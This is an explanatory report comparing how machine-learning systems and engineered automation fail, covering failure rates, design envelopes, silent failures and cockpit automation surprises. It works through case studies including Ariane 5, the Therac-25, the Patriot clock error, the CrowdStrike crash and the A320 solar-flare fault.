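# How machine-learning systems fail, compared with engineered automation

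## What is a failure profile, and which systems are compared?

A system's failure profile describes how often it fails, on which inputs, how badly, how visibly, how repeatably, and how these change over time. Engineers have long studied the failures of autopilots, railway signals and payroll programs, whose behaviour people specify and program. Developers of machine-learning systems instead fit a model's many adjustable numbers to data, so most of the system's behaviour comes from examples rather than written instructions. Image classifiers and the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots and software agents are built this way.

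A common view is that engineered automation fails at the edge of the conditions its designers planned for, while learned systems also fail well inside the conditions they seem to cover. The difference, if it is real, matters most to overseers, the people and bodies (such as pilots, hospitals and regulators) that must decide when to rely on a system, check it or stop it. A system that fails fairly often, but where and when overseers expect it to, can be easier to manage than one that fails much less often when nobody knows which cases to check.

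### Failures, specifications and envelopes

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the usual starting point for the vocabulary of failure. It defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. Either the system departs from its functional specification (the description of what it should do), or it follows the specification and the specification is wrong. People may recognise a failure of the second kind only by its consequences, and may disagree about whether it was a failure at all.

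Learned systems tend to have less complete specifications. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) treats a learned model as a function *f* from inputs to outputs, which should match a true function *g* that developers usually do not know. They have a sample of *g*, made up of examples labelled with the right answers. They can still write a requirement such as "detect the sign", but no document specifies which arrangements of pixels make up a sign. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) uses the software-testing term "oracle" for the procedure that decides whether a failure occurred, whether by specification, automated check or human review. An oracle can itself be mistaken, and judging the tone of an email is harder than checking a sum.

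The input space is the set of all inputs a system could receive. It is usually far too large to test in full. For example, the number of possible greyscale images of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 24,000 digits. The input space also contains many inputs that a person would consider the same. In Zhao's example, a calculator receives "17+25" with and without spaces. A programmer can make the calculator ignore the spaces, but an LLM may answer one wording of a request correctly and an equivalent wording incorrectly.

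The design envelope is the range of conditions for which people specified and tested a system. For road vehicles, the formal equivalent is the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), using a definition from the engineering body SAE International, defines this as the conditions for which makers design a driving system, including limits of weather, geography and time of day. A list of conditions is not enough for safety, so guidance from the University of York also requires the vehicle to detect when the conditions no longer hold, and then to hand control to a driver or bring itself to a safe state. The envelope describes the conditions the maker intended, but the vehicle may end up in others, so NIST, the US standards institute, has proposed a separate structured description of the operating environment.

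Users rarely consult the envelope. The apparent domain is the range of conditions in which they reasonably believe a system works, and a gap between it and the envelope can kill people. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, examined 956 reported crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (NHTSA, 2024) describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Of the 467 crashes kept for analysis, 145 were departures from the road in low-traction conditions, such as wet surfaces. Tesla recommended against using Autopilot in such conditions, but drivers could still switch it on.

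### Which systems are compared

Engineered automation means a machine or program whose behaviour people specified and wrote for stated operating conditions. Control automation, such as an autopilot or a reactor protection system, fits this definition closely because it has a narrow task and its makers wrote down its operating conditions. Conventional software in general fits it more loosely. People wrote every line of a billing program or an operating system, but they may have stated the operating conditions vaguely or not at all. Learned systems get their behaviour mainly from fitting a model to data. They range from a sign detector with one job to an LLM agent that takes almost any request.

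Control automation and conventional software need separate treatment because an autopilot and a chatbot differ in two ways. The chatbot learned its behaviour from data, and its task is far wider, with hardly any stated limits. If its failures are harder to foresee, either difference could be the reason. Conventional software helps to separate these explanations because people wrote it, but often without setting limits on its task.

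Some AI systems count as conventional software on the definitions used here. Expert systems, an older form of AI, are in this group. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that they reasoned by explicit rules that a person could inspect. Randomness also does not reliably distinguish machine-learning systems from conventional software. Pai notes that a trained model that no longer changes gives the same response to an identical input every time, right or wrong, just as a fixed program does. LLM services often use random choice when they generate text, but developers add this randomness to the model by design.

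Real products mix these kinds of system. Pai's example is an aircraft system that warns the crew when a taxiing plane nears a restricted area. A camera sends video to conventional software that prepares the images. A neural network then looks for "No Entry" signs in each image. Written logic counts the detections across twelve images and confirms a sign once the count reaches a threshold. A written controller then raises the alert. The system might miss a sign because the network failed to detect it or because an engineer set the threshold too high.

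Sometimes a system fails even though no part looks faulty in isolation. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and makes the wrong repair. "Learned system" is shorthand for a product like this, whose behaviour is mostly learned, and the label should not be used to assume which component failed.

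### The failure rate and what it leaves out

The basic formula is the same for every kind of system:

failure rate = Σ P(x) × F(x), summed over all inputs x

P(x) is the share of use in which input x occurs, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. Zhao gives the sum of P(x)F(x) over all inputs for safety software, and Pai gives it for a neural network. If the system makes random choices, F(x) is instead the probability that it fails on x.

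Because the formula includes P(x), a failure rate describes a system in a particular use, and two people running the same program can have different rates. Zhao reports that OpenAI's model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user who draws nine questions in ten from the easier set would therefore have a failure rate of about 13%, while a user with the opposite mix would have one of about 41%. The rate can also change after release, without any change to the system, if the inputs drift away from the data used to build it (distribution shift).

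The same weighting makes a count of known faults a poor guide to how often software will fail. In a study of nine large IBM software products that Zhao cites, about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

A system's average performance doesn't show which conditions make it fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an average performance of 62.5%. One does worse as roads get more winding, another does worse as fog thickens, and two more depend on both conditions together. For the remaining two, neither fog nor bends explain the pattern of failures in any simple way. A passenger heading for the mountains could use a weather report and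 a map to decide whether to trust any of the first four systems, but would be guessing with the other two.

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and fails on 100 of them. If all 100 failures lie in one region of the input space, and an alarm flags exactly those cases, an overseer can catch every failure by checking 100 cases. If the failures are instead scattered and nothing flags them, an overseer who checks 500 cases at random should expect to catch about 5 failures and miss about 95. Catching 95 would take about 9,500 checks.

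The 500 random checks do tell the overseer a fair amount about how often the system fails, but very little about where the other 95 failures are. Five failures in 500 suggest a rate of about 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.3% to 2.3%. Intermediate arrangements are probably more common than either extreme. An alarm might mark 1,000 cases that include all 100 failures, so the overseer can catch every failure with 1,000 checks. Or the failures might form a cluster that nobody has marked. The five found at random will then resemble one another, and the overseer can search similar cases for more. How much a few discoveries help therefore depends on the shape of the failure regions, the connected parts of the input space in which every input makes the system fail.

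Systems with the same failure rate can also differ in repeatability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency by running each task several times, recording the share of successes, *p*, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the rest has the same failure rate as one with a 50% chance of success on every attempt. The first scores 1 for consistency, while the second scores close to 0 when each task is run many times. A user can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but the second agent's failures follow no such pattern.

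### Announced and silent failure

An announced failure comes with an alarm, an error message or a drop in stated confidence. A silent failure is a wrong output with none of these. Avižienis and colleagues call these "signaled" and "unsignaled" failures, and use "silent failure" only for a system that delivers no output at all, which users may notice quickly. This report's definition is closer to the criterion in *RITE* (2026), a study of AI shopping agents: a software tool returns an answer that is valid in form but wrong in content, and raises no error.

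Control automation is often built to announce its failures because regulators require it. US Federal Aviation Administration rules (FAA, 2022) require that each pilot get a timely visual and auditory warning after the autopilot disengages, distinct from every other cockpit warning. Such a rule does not guarantee a warning when an autopilot stays engaged and does the wrong thing.

Avižienis and colleagues observe that warning mechanisms also fail, either by sounding when nothing is wrong or by staying silent when something is. For many learned systems, the nearest thing to an alarm is a confidence score. Its usefulness depends partly on calibration, which is how closely confidence scores match the share of answers that are right.

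Learned and engineered components can both fail silently, even within the same product. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent incidents in a personal-assistant system built around LLMs, which went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In four of them, a language model turned corrupted input into fluent but false text. One model received a stored error page and wrote a report about a crisis at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Most of the other incidents had more familiar causes, such as skipped installation steps and code that discarded error messages. People discovered about 70% of the incidents by reading the output and noticing something wrong. The paper covers a single system and only silent incidents, so its figures don't measure how common silent failures are.

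### Rate, location and timing

"Predictable" can mean three things to an overseer. Rate predictability is knowing how often a system will fail over many cases. Location predictability is knowing which cases it will fail on. Timing predictability is knowing about a failure early enough to act. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* similarly distinguishes predictions for a batch of inputs from predictions for a single input, and short horizons from long ones. Its formal definition also makes predictability depend on the predictor and the resources available, so an engineer with a year of driving logs may see a pattern that a passenger misses. Rabanser and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean how well an agent's stated confidence indicates whether it will succeed.

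Someone can have any of these kinds of knowledge without the others. The overseer who checked 500 random cases could estimate the failure rate decently but knew almost nothing about the location of failures. Someone who knows that a car fails in fog knows the location, but can't predict next winter's failure rate without knowing how much fog there will be.

How early a warning must come depends on what the overseer must do with it. In Pai's aircraft example, the plane taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, and the system must detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. The pilot needs 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the plane by 6 metres per second each second. The plane therefore travels about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and about 20 while it brakes, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the system to find the sign and raise the alert. A correct alert two seconds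 later would be too late to help a pilot who had not already seen the sign.

An investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, a camera-based driver-assistance system, focused on a delay of this sort. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system in the crashes under review did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA was still requesting information from Tesla in July 2026 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026), so these concerns were still under investigation.

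The question is whether overseers can predict the failures of learned systems better or worse than those of engineered automation. The answer may differ for the rate, location and timing of failures, and may depend on whether the learned system is compared with an autopilot or with ordinary software.

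## How does engineered automation fail at the limits of its design?

Many automatic controllers work by feedback. A sensor measures a quantity such as temperature or altitude, the controller compares the reading with a target, and an actuator (a valve, a motor, a movable surface on a wing) pushes the quantity back toward the target. Feedback corrects for disturbances that nobody predicted individually, so such a system can work well over a wide range of conditions. It can also appear to work almost perfectly until it can correct no further, and then fail abruptly.

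### Saturation

Take a constructed example of a controller that holds a quantity at its target. A disturbance *d* pushes the quantity away, the controller supplies a correction *u* in the opposite direction, and the error *e* is the distance from the target. Two rules describe the system:

change in *e* per second = *d* − *u*

*u* = 100 × *e*, up to a maximum of 10

With a disturbance of 5, the error *e* grows to 0.05, where the correction also reaches 5 and the error stops growing. With a disturbance of 12, the correction stops at 10, so the remaining 2 units go uncorrected and the error grows by 2 every second.

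| Disturbance | Correction supplied | Share of maximum in use | Error after one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 20% | 0.02 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 0.05 |
| 9 | 9 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 0.10 |
| 11 | 10 | 100% | about 60 |
| 12 | 10 | 100% | about 120 |

Raising the disturbance from 9 to 10 adds 0.01 to the error, while raising it from 10 to 11 adds about 60. Above 10, the controller's output is stuck at its maximum, which engineers call saturation. No part has broken, and the controller follows its rules throughout. The error persists even after the disturbance drops. If the disturbance falls from 12 to 9 after a minute, the controller has only 1 unit of spare output and needs about two minutes to remove the error.

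An operator who watched only the error would get no useful warning, because the error stays close to zero up to the limit. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects until the failure is beyond control. Woods and Sarter (1998) describe the same problem in aircraft in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. Automation can silently compensate for uneven lift, caused by icing or engine trouble, until it nears the limit of its authority. The crew may then take over late and unprepared. In the constructed example, if the controller disconnected at a disturbance of 12, its 10 units of correction would be lost, and the error would grow by 12 a second instead of 2 until the operator responded.

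### Sensors, rules and disconnects

Sensors have limits as well. Suppose a sensor measures temperatures up to 100 degrees and reads 100 for anything hotter. A controller with a target of 95 will compute an error of 5 and apply the same modest cooling whether the true temperature is 100 or 150, even with plenty of cooling in reserve. Monitoring how much of the available cooling is in use won't reveal the problem, so engineers need a separate check, such as an alarm when the reading is at the top of the sensor's range.

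Engineered automation follows rules for distinct situations. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes a program as a finite automaton, which has sets of inputs, internal states and outputs, and rules that determine the next state and output. It works properly only when the input belongs to a category that the designer defined. Otherwise, depending on its code, the program may stop, repeat its last output or apply a default meant for something else. Suppose one rule starts a pump when a tank is less than 40% full, and another stops it above 60%. Between those levels, the pump stays on or off as it was. If the program restarts after a power cut with the tank at 50%, neither rule applies and there is no previous state to continue. This gap is in the middle of the tank's normal range, where testers may be less likely to look than at the ends.

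Engineers sometimes design automation to disengage at a limit. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes an example in the Boeing 737-300, whose autopilots can follow a radio beam called the glideslope down towards the runway. If the signal disappears below 1,500 feet, both autopilots disengage. Above 1,500 feet, the aircraft continues at its current rate of descent. The glideslope indicator vanishes from the main attitude display, and a warning flag appears only on a standby instrument. A pilot therefore has to know the altitude rule to predict what the aircraft will do when the signal is lost.

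### Brittleness and the operator's share

The systems engineer David Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, calls a system brittle if its performance drops rapidly or collapses when events push it past its boundary. Every system has a boundary because its resources are finite and its environment varies. The opposite of brittleness is "graceful extensibility", the ability to stretch past the boundary by bringing in new resources, priorities and ways of working, as hospital emergency departments do after a mass-casualty event.

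The hold controller has no such ability. Woods measures the risk of saturation by comparing a system's remaining capacity with current and coming demands. At a disturbance of 9, the controller has 1 unit of capacity left, which is enough in steady conditions but not if gusts regularly add 3.

People often handle what automation cannot, but Bainbridge argued that automation itself makes them less able to do so. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate what they can and leave people the tasks they can't automate. One of these is taking over in abnormal conditions, which may demand more skill than routine control. Yet manual skills fade without use, and someone who has not been controlling a plant lacks a current picture of its state. Manual operators may come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build up that picture, but an operator who must take over suddenly has no time to do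 this.

Monitoring is also hard because, according to Bainbridge, even motivated people cannot keep an effective visual watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Alarms therefore have to detect these events, and somebody must then notice if the alarms fail. The most successful automation gives operators the least practice, so it may need the greatest investment in training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but that these ironies remained.

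Bainbridge also wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously", and advised against computers whose performance degrades gracefully. The person monitoring a machine may not notice if it gets worse gradually. This advice is compatible with Woods's graceful extensibility, despite the apparent conflict, because graceful extensibility is a property of the wider system, including its people, who can only bring in more resources if they notice the trouble.

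### Why these failures should be foreseeable

In principle, an overseer can know a lot about the hold controller's failures in advance. Its designers can specify that it fails when the disturbance stays above 10. Because its behaviour is deterministic, engineers can find the limit by gradually raising the disturbance, and can expect the same result if they repeat the test. The controller also computes its own correction, so a display can show how much more correction is available. An overseer therefore has good location predictability and often some timing predictability. Rate predictability also requires a record of how often disturbances exceed 10 where the system operates.

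A real system's limits can differ from its documented ones. Wear might reduce the maximum correction from 10 to 8 while the manual still lists 10. Woods notes that boundaries can be blurred or can move, and that people easily become overconfident about where they are. The documented limits may also leave out conditions that matter, as with the software of the Ariane 5 rocket and the Therac-25 radiation machine, which failed in apparently normal use.

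Monitoring the limit doesn't guarantee enough time to act, either. An alarm at 90% of capacity gives plenty of warning if ice builds up slowly, but almost none if a gust raises the disturbance from 5 to 12 within a second. Woods and Sarter observe that engineers often set alarms to go off too early or too late, and that playing a sound every time the automation acts may be too much. They recommend feedback that increases gradually as the automation has more difficulty or moves towards the end of its range.

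### Automation surprises in the cockpit

Airline cockpits are a demanding test of whether written, deterministic behaviour is enough, because trained professionals oversee the automation. Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings used the term "automation surprise" for cases where the automatic flight system does something its crew did not expect, or does not do something they did expect. One common source is mode confusion, in which a pilot acts as though one mode were active when the aircraft is in another, and the same input has different effects in the two modes.

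Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and 135 (15%) replied. Of these, 67% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% that it still had modes and features they did not understand. Because so few pilots replied, those who had trouble with the automation may be over-represented. However, an earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots found a broadly similar figure for surprise, about 55%.

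In many of the incidents the pilots described, the automation was doing what its designers intended. In 28 reports, the system had changed mode without a command from the pilot. Most often, the pilot had selected a fixed rate of climb or descent that took the airspeed out of its target range, and the system switched modes to protect the speed. The aircraft's vertical speed could then change dramatically without any action by the crew. Designers had planned this response to a limit, but pilots found it difficult to track on the cockpit displays.

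Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots, 14 with line experience on the aircraft and six near the end of their training, on a one-hour simulated flight. Fewer than six had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. They did much worse on rarer events. When the researchers asked how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 described pulling back the throttles without disconnecting the autothrottle, the system that controls engine thrust. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle would push the throttles forward again. Only four pilots gave the right answer immediately, and one of them did not know why it was right.

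The researchers also simulated a loss of the glideslope signal at about 3,000 feet. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display where the indications had disappeared. Just over half could explain the consequences at that height, but only 15% knew what would happen below 1,500 feet, where the autopilots disconnect. Some pilots, including one who commented "I never knew that I did not know this," were unaware of the gaps in their knowledge until the test.

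These figures show that experience of normal operation can leave people mistaken about what happens at a limit. They don't measure how often pilots make such mistakes in service, because the researchers built the flight around known trouble spots.

In another simulator study, *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995), 12 airline pilots flew landing approaches by setting an angle of descent. On one approach, an experimenter triggered the vertical-speed mode instead, which made the aircraft descend much faster. Ten of the 12 pilots had not noticed the change before the aircraft strayed significantly from its path. Sarter and Woods point out that on one type of aircraft, a setting of 2.5 degrees looks almost the same as one of 2,500 feet per minute. At 140 knots, an aircraft descending at 2.5 degrees loses about 620 feet per minute, so a pilot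 who confused the two settings would descend about four times as fast as intended.

Cockpit displays show the active mode, but pilots often miss changes to it. Boeing research quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) found that pilots missed 30–40% of mode changes on the main flight display, even though a green box briefly highlighted each one.

The number of rules is part of the difficulty. *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (Feary, McCrobie and colleagues, 1998) cites an analysis that found 289 rules for selecting targets and control modes in the guidance software of the MD-11 airliner. An engineer with the list could work out what the software would do next, but a pilot had to infer it from several displays, often during a busy climb or descent. Woods and Sarter conclude that automation is most likely to surprise its users when it acts without an immediately preceding instruction,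 they have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

### Training and better displays

If missing knowledge and weak feedback cause the surprises, training and better displays should reduce them. The survey by Sarter and Woods gives this some support. Among pilots new to computerised cockpits, 72% said the automation still surprised them, compared with 42% of those who had flown another aircraft with a computerised cockpit, though the second group had only 19 pilots.

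Feary and colleagues tested the idea with 27 MD-11 pilots. One group received no extra training, and a second spent up to two hours learning the logic of vertical guidance. A third had the same training and used a new display, which named the aircraft's overall behaviour, such as "late descent", instead of separate control modes. The researchers stopped the simulator at eight points and asked the pilots to predict the next mode display. The untrained group scored 79%, the trained group 86% and the group with the new display 91%. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant.

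The group with the new display had the least experience on the MD-11, so experience doesn't explain its lead. But its task was somewhat different, because the new display had fewer separate items to predict. All three groups also took an identical quiz. The group with the new display scored 80% on questions about what the aircraft was currently doing, and the untrained group scored 65%. On questions about what the aircraft would do next, they scored 83% and 79%. The display and training together therefore seem to have helped pilots understand what the aircraft was doing more than predict what it would do next. No group used the new display without training.

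Training is also limited because, as Bainbridge pointed out, instructors cannot simulate unknown faults, so for extreme situations they have to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Airlines may not fully teach even the automation's known behaviour. US authorities completed new standards for flight guidance systems in 2006, but *Simulation Study of Technology for Predicted Flight Deck Alerting of Energy* (2020) still listed automation surprise and mode confusion among the contributors to accidents worldwide, and reported that pilots received little training in understanding what the automation was doing.

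A computer can make the prediction instead. At NASA, Shish, Young and colleagues ran simulator tests of a system that uses the current state of the aircraft's automation to calculate its path for the next five minutes, and draws that path for the crew. If the prediction was accurate, a pilot could see that the aircraft was going to miss an assigned altitude, and would not have to work through the automation's rules to find out.

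## Why did Ariane 5, the Therac-25 and other software fail in apparently normal use?

Overseers can plan for a limit only if somebody has identified it. In several well-documented accidents, software failed during work that looked routine because it had limits its users did not know about. Investigators often had the code and recorded data, so they could trace many of these failures step by step.

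### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and exploded on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the weather was acceptable and the engines ignited normally. The failure began in the two inertial reference systems, which used gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure the rocket's orientation and movement. The main computer used these measurements to steer the rocket. One system was active and the other was a backup with identical hardware and software. Their design and nearly all of their software came from the older Ariane 4.

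Part of this software aligned each unit before launch by finding north and the direction of gravity. The calculation assumed a stationary rocket, so its results were meaningless after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it still kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This allowed the launch team to stop the countdown in its last seconds and resume without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. The team used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the developers kept it so that the two rockets would share software. The Inquiry Board presumed that they had not wanted to change something that worked well.

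The alignment routine calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. On Ariane 4's path, the value stayed within this limit for the whole 40 seconds, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 37 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, the value became too large to convert, and the software raised an exception (a signal that an instruction has failed).

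The exception alone need not have destroyed the rocket, but the specification required a unit to respond to any exception by shutting down its processor. The backup shut down first. The active unit, running the same code on the same movements, followed about 0.05 seconds later. It then transmitted diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, the rocket turned sharply, and aerodynamic forces broke it apart. The shutdown rule was reasonable for a random hardware fault, because a healthy backup could take over, but when both units had the same design error, the rule shut down both.

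Years before the accident, engineers had looked for operations that could cause an exception and found seven variables at risk during conversion. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below a target of 80%, and partly because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values in range. This belief was wrong for the horizontal-velocity value, and the Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check it. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

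Testers did not run the units through a simulated Ariane 5 flight, because the specification did not call for it, though they did subject them to harsher environmental conditions than they expected on Ariane 5. Other engineers simulated the complete flight many times, but with software models in place of the real units. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concluded that simulating the flight in the unit tests, or using the real units in the complete simulations, could have revealed the error. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with data from the actual flight and reproduced the failure.

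### The Therac-25 and the Therac-20

Between June 1985 and January 1987, at least six patients received massive overdoses from the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' records.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times as strong, because equipment in the beam's path absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the machine produced the X-ray current while the turntable was in another position, it could deliver an enormous dose. The earlier Therac-20 had independent hardware to prevent such errors, but the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied largely on software in the Therac-25.

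On 21 March 1986, an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, was preparing a patient for electron treatment. She typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor up and changed it to "e". The other entries were correct, so she pressed return several times to get back to the bottom of the screen. The screen showed that the beam was ready. When she turned it on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54".

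Her quick correction had triggered a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of tasks running at the same time. When the cursor first reached the bottom of the screen, the program treated the prescription as complete and began setting the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about 8 seconds. Its designers meant it to check for edits during this time, but the code switched off the check after the first of several short delays. If an operator changed the mode and returned to the bottom of the screen within the 8 seconds, this part of the program missed the change. A separate task detected it and moved the turntable to the electron position. The beam settings were still those for X-rays, and apparently no part of the software checked that they matched the turntable position.

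The display then showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 monitor units of radiation requested. Later simulations suggested that the dose was 16,500 to 25,000 rads, when the prescribed dose was 180. The chambers that measured the dose had saturated, so their reading was too low. The clinic's manuals did not explain Malfunction 54, and the machine let the operator resume treatment with a single key. She did so because the machine often paused, and this had previously caused only inconvenience. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The patient died from complications of the overdose five months later.

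Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day but could not reproduce the malfunction, and one reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. The clinic resumed treatments on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks. The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, then went through the steps with the operator, and they found that the malfunction depended on the speed of editing. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce it at will.

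The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 over two years before the first accident. That record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If each patient counts as an independent trial, 500 trials without a failure are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 0.6%, or about one patient in 170. The operator had also become faster with experience, so the rapid edits that triggered the fault had probably become more common over time.

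A different fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. While the machine waited for the operator to finish setting up, the program repeatedly added 1 to a variable. The software checked the turntable's position only when this variable was not zero. The variable occupied one byte, which can hold no number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command at one of those moments, while the turntable was in a position meant only for using a light to align the patient. The patient, whose prescription totalled 86 rads, may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads. Operators could not see the variable, so they could not tell when the program would skip the check.

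AECL had also given users false reassurance. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it could not reproduce the fault but suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position. It modified the system and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. Yet it conceded to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure what had caused the accident. When a patient at Yakima developed unexplained skin damage after treatment that December, the claimed improvement was one reason staff did not suspect an overdose. AECL's original 1983 safety analysis had excluded any remaining programming errors and given the event "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the figure.

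The Therac-20 is close to a controlled comparison. Its software contained the same editing bug that killed two people in Tyler, but it had kept its hardware protection. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that the machine's fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week when new students were using it, and then not at all for months. After hearing about the Therac-25, he experimented and found that certain editing sequences blew the fuses. Beginners triggered the bug more often because they made many kinds of mistake and corrected them in unusual ways. The protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the bug was only a nuisance.

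### Patriot, CrowdStrike and the A320

On 25 February 1991, a US Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, traced the failure to a rounding error. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second, then converted the count to seconds with only 24 bits of precision. One-tenth has no exact binary form, so the conversion lost about a millionth of the elapsed time. The computer used the time to calculate the range gate, the area where the radar should next look for a missile, so the gate moved further from the target the longer the battery ran.

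| Hours of continuous operation | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After a Patriot battery had run continuously for about 20 hours, the target lay outside its range gate. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours. Designers had intended the Patriot to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place, mainly against aircraft, but in the Gulf War it guarded fixed sites against much faster missiles.

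This failure was about as predictable as the saturation of a simple controller. Two weeks before the attack, the US Army received Israeli data that showed a 20% shift in the range gate after 8 hours. The shift grew in proportion to running time and tracking would fail at 50%, so one multiplication gives a limit of 20 hours. Army officials did not work out this limit because they assumed other users were not running the system that long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

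On 19 July 2024, with no such warning, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. Falcon includes machine-learning models, but the update consisted of matching rules that engineers had written. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a definition file listed 21 input fields for one type of rule, while the code supplied only 20. The mismatch caused no crashes for months because every such rule, in tests and in earlier releases, had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches any value, so the program did not need to read that input. One of the new rules required a specific value, so the program tried to read the missing input, went past the end of the list in memory, and crashed the operating system.

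The rule had passed validation because the validation program was also written on the assumption of 21 inputs. A staged release could have exposed the problem on a few machines first, but CrowdStrike had not used one. Within a week, the company added a check on the list's size. It also introduced staged releases and tests that use a specific value in every field. By 29 July, about 99% of the affected software was back online.

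Investigators have not yet explained the Airbus A320 case as fully. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. The autopilot stayed engaged and corrected the path after a few seconds. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) text reproduced in NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database.

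Four weeks later, Airbus told airlines that one of the aircraft's flight-control computers was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. Airbus had developed that version to reduce the risk of losing control in flight. The company warned that in the worst case the fault could overstress the aircraft's structure, according to its message quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reported that as many as 6,000 jets might need the fix. European regulators required it before an affected aircraft's next flight. For many aircraft, the fix was to reinstall the previous version, which took about three hours, according to AeroMorning. By 1 December, fewer than 100 jets were still on the ground, according to *Single event upset*, from the Belgian solar research centre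 SIDC.

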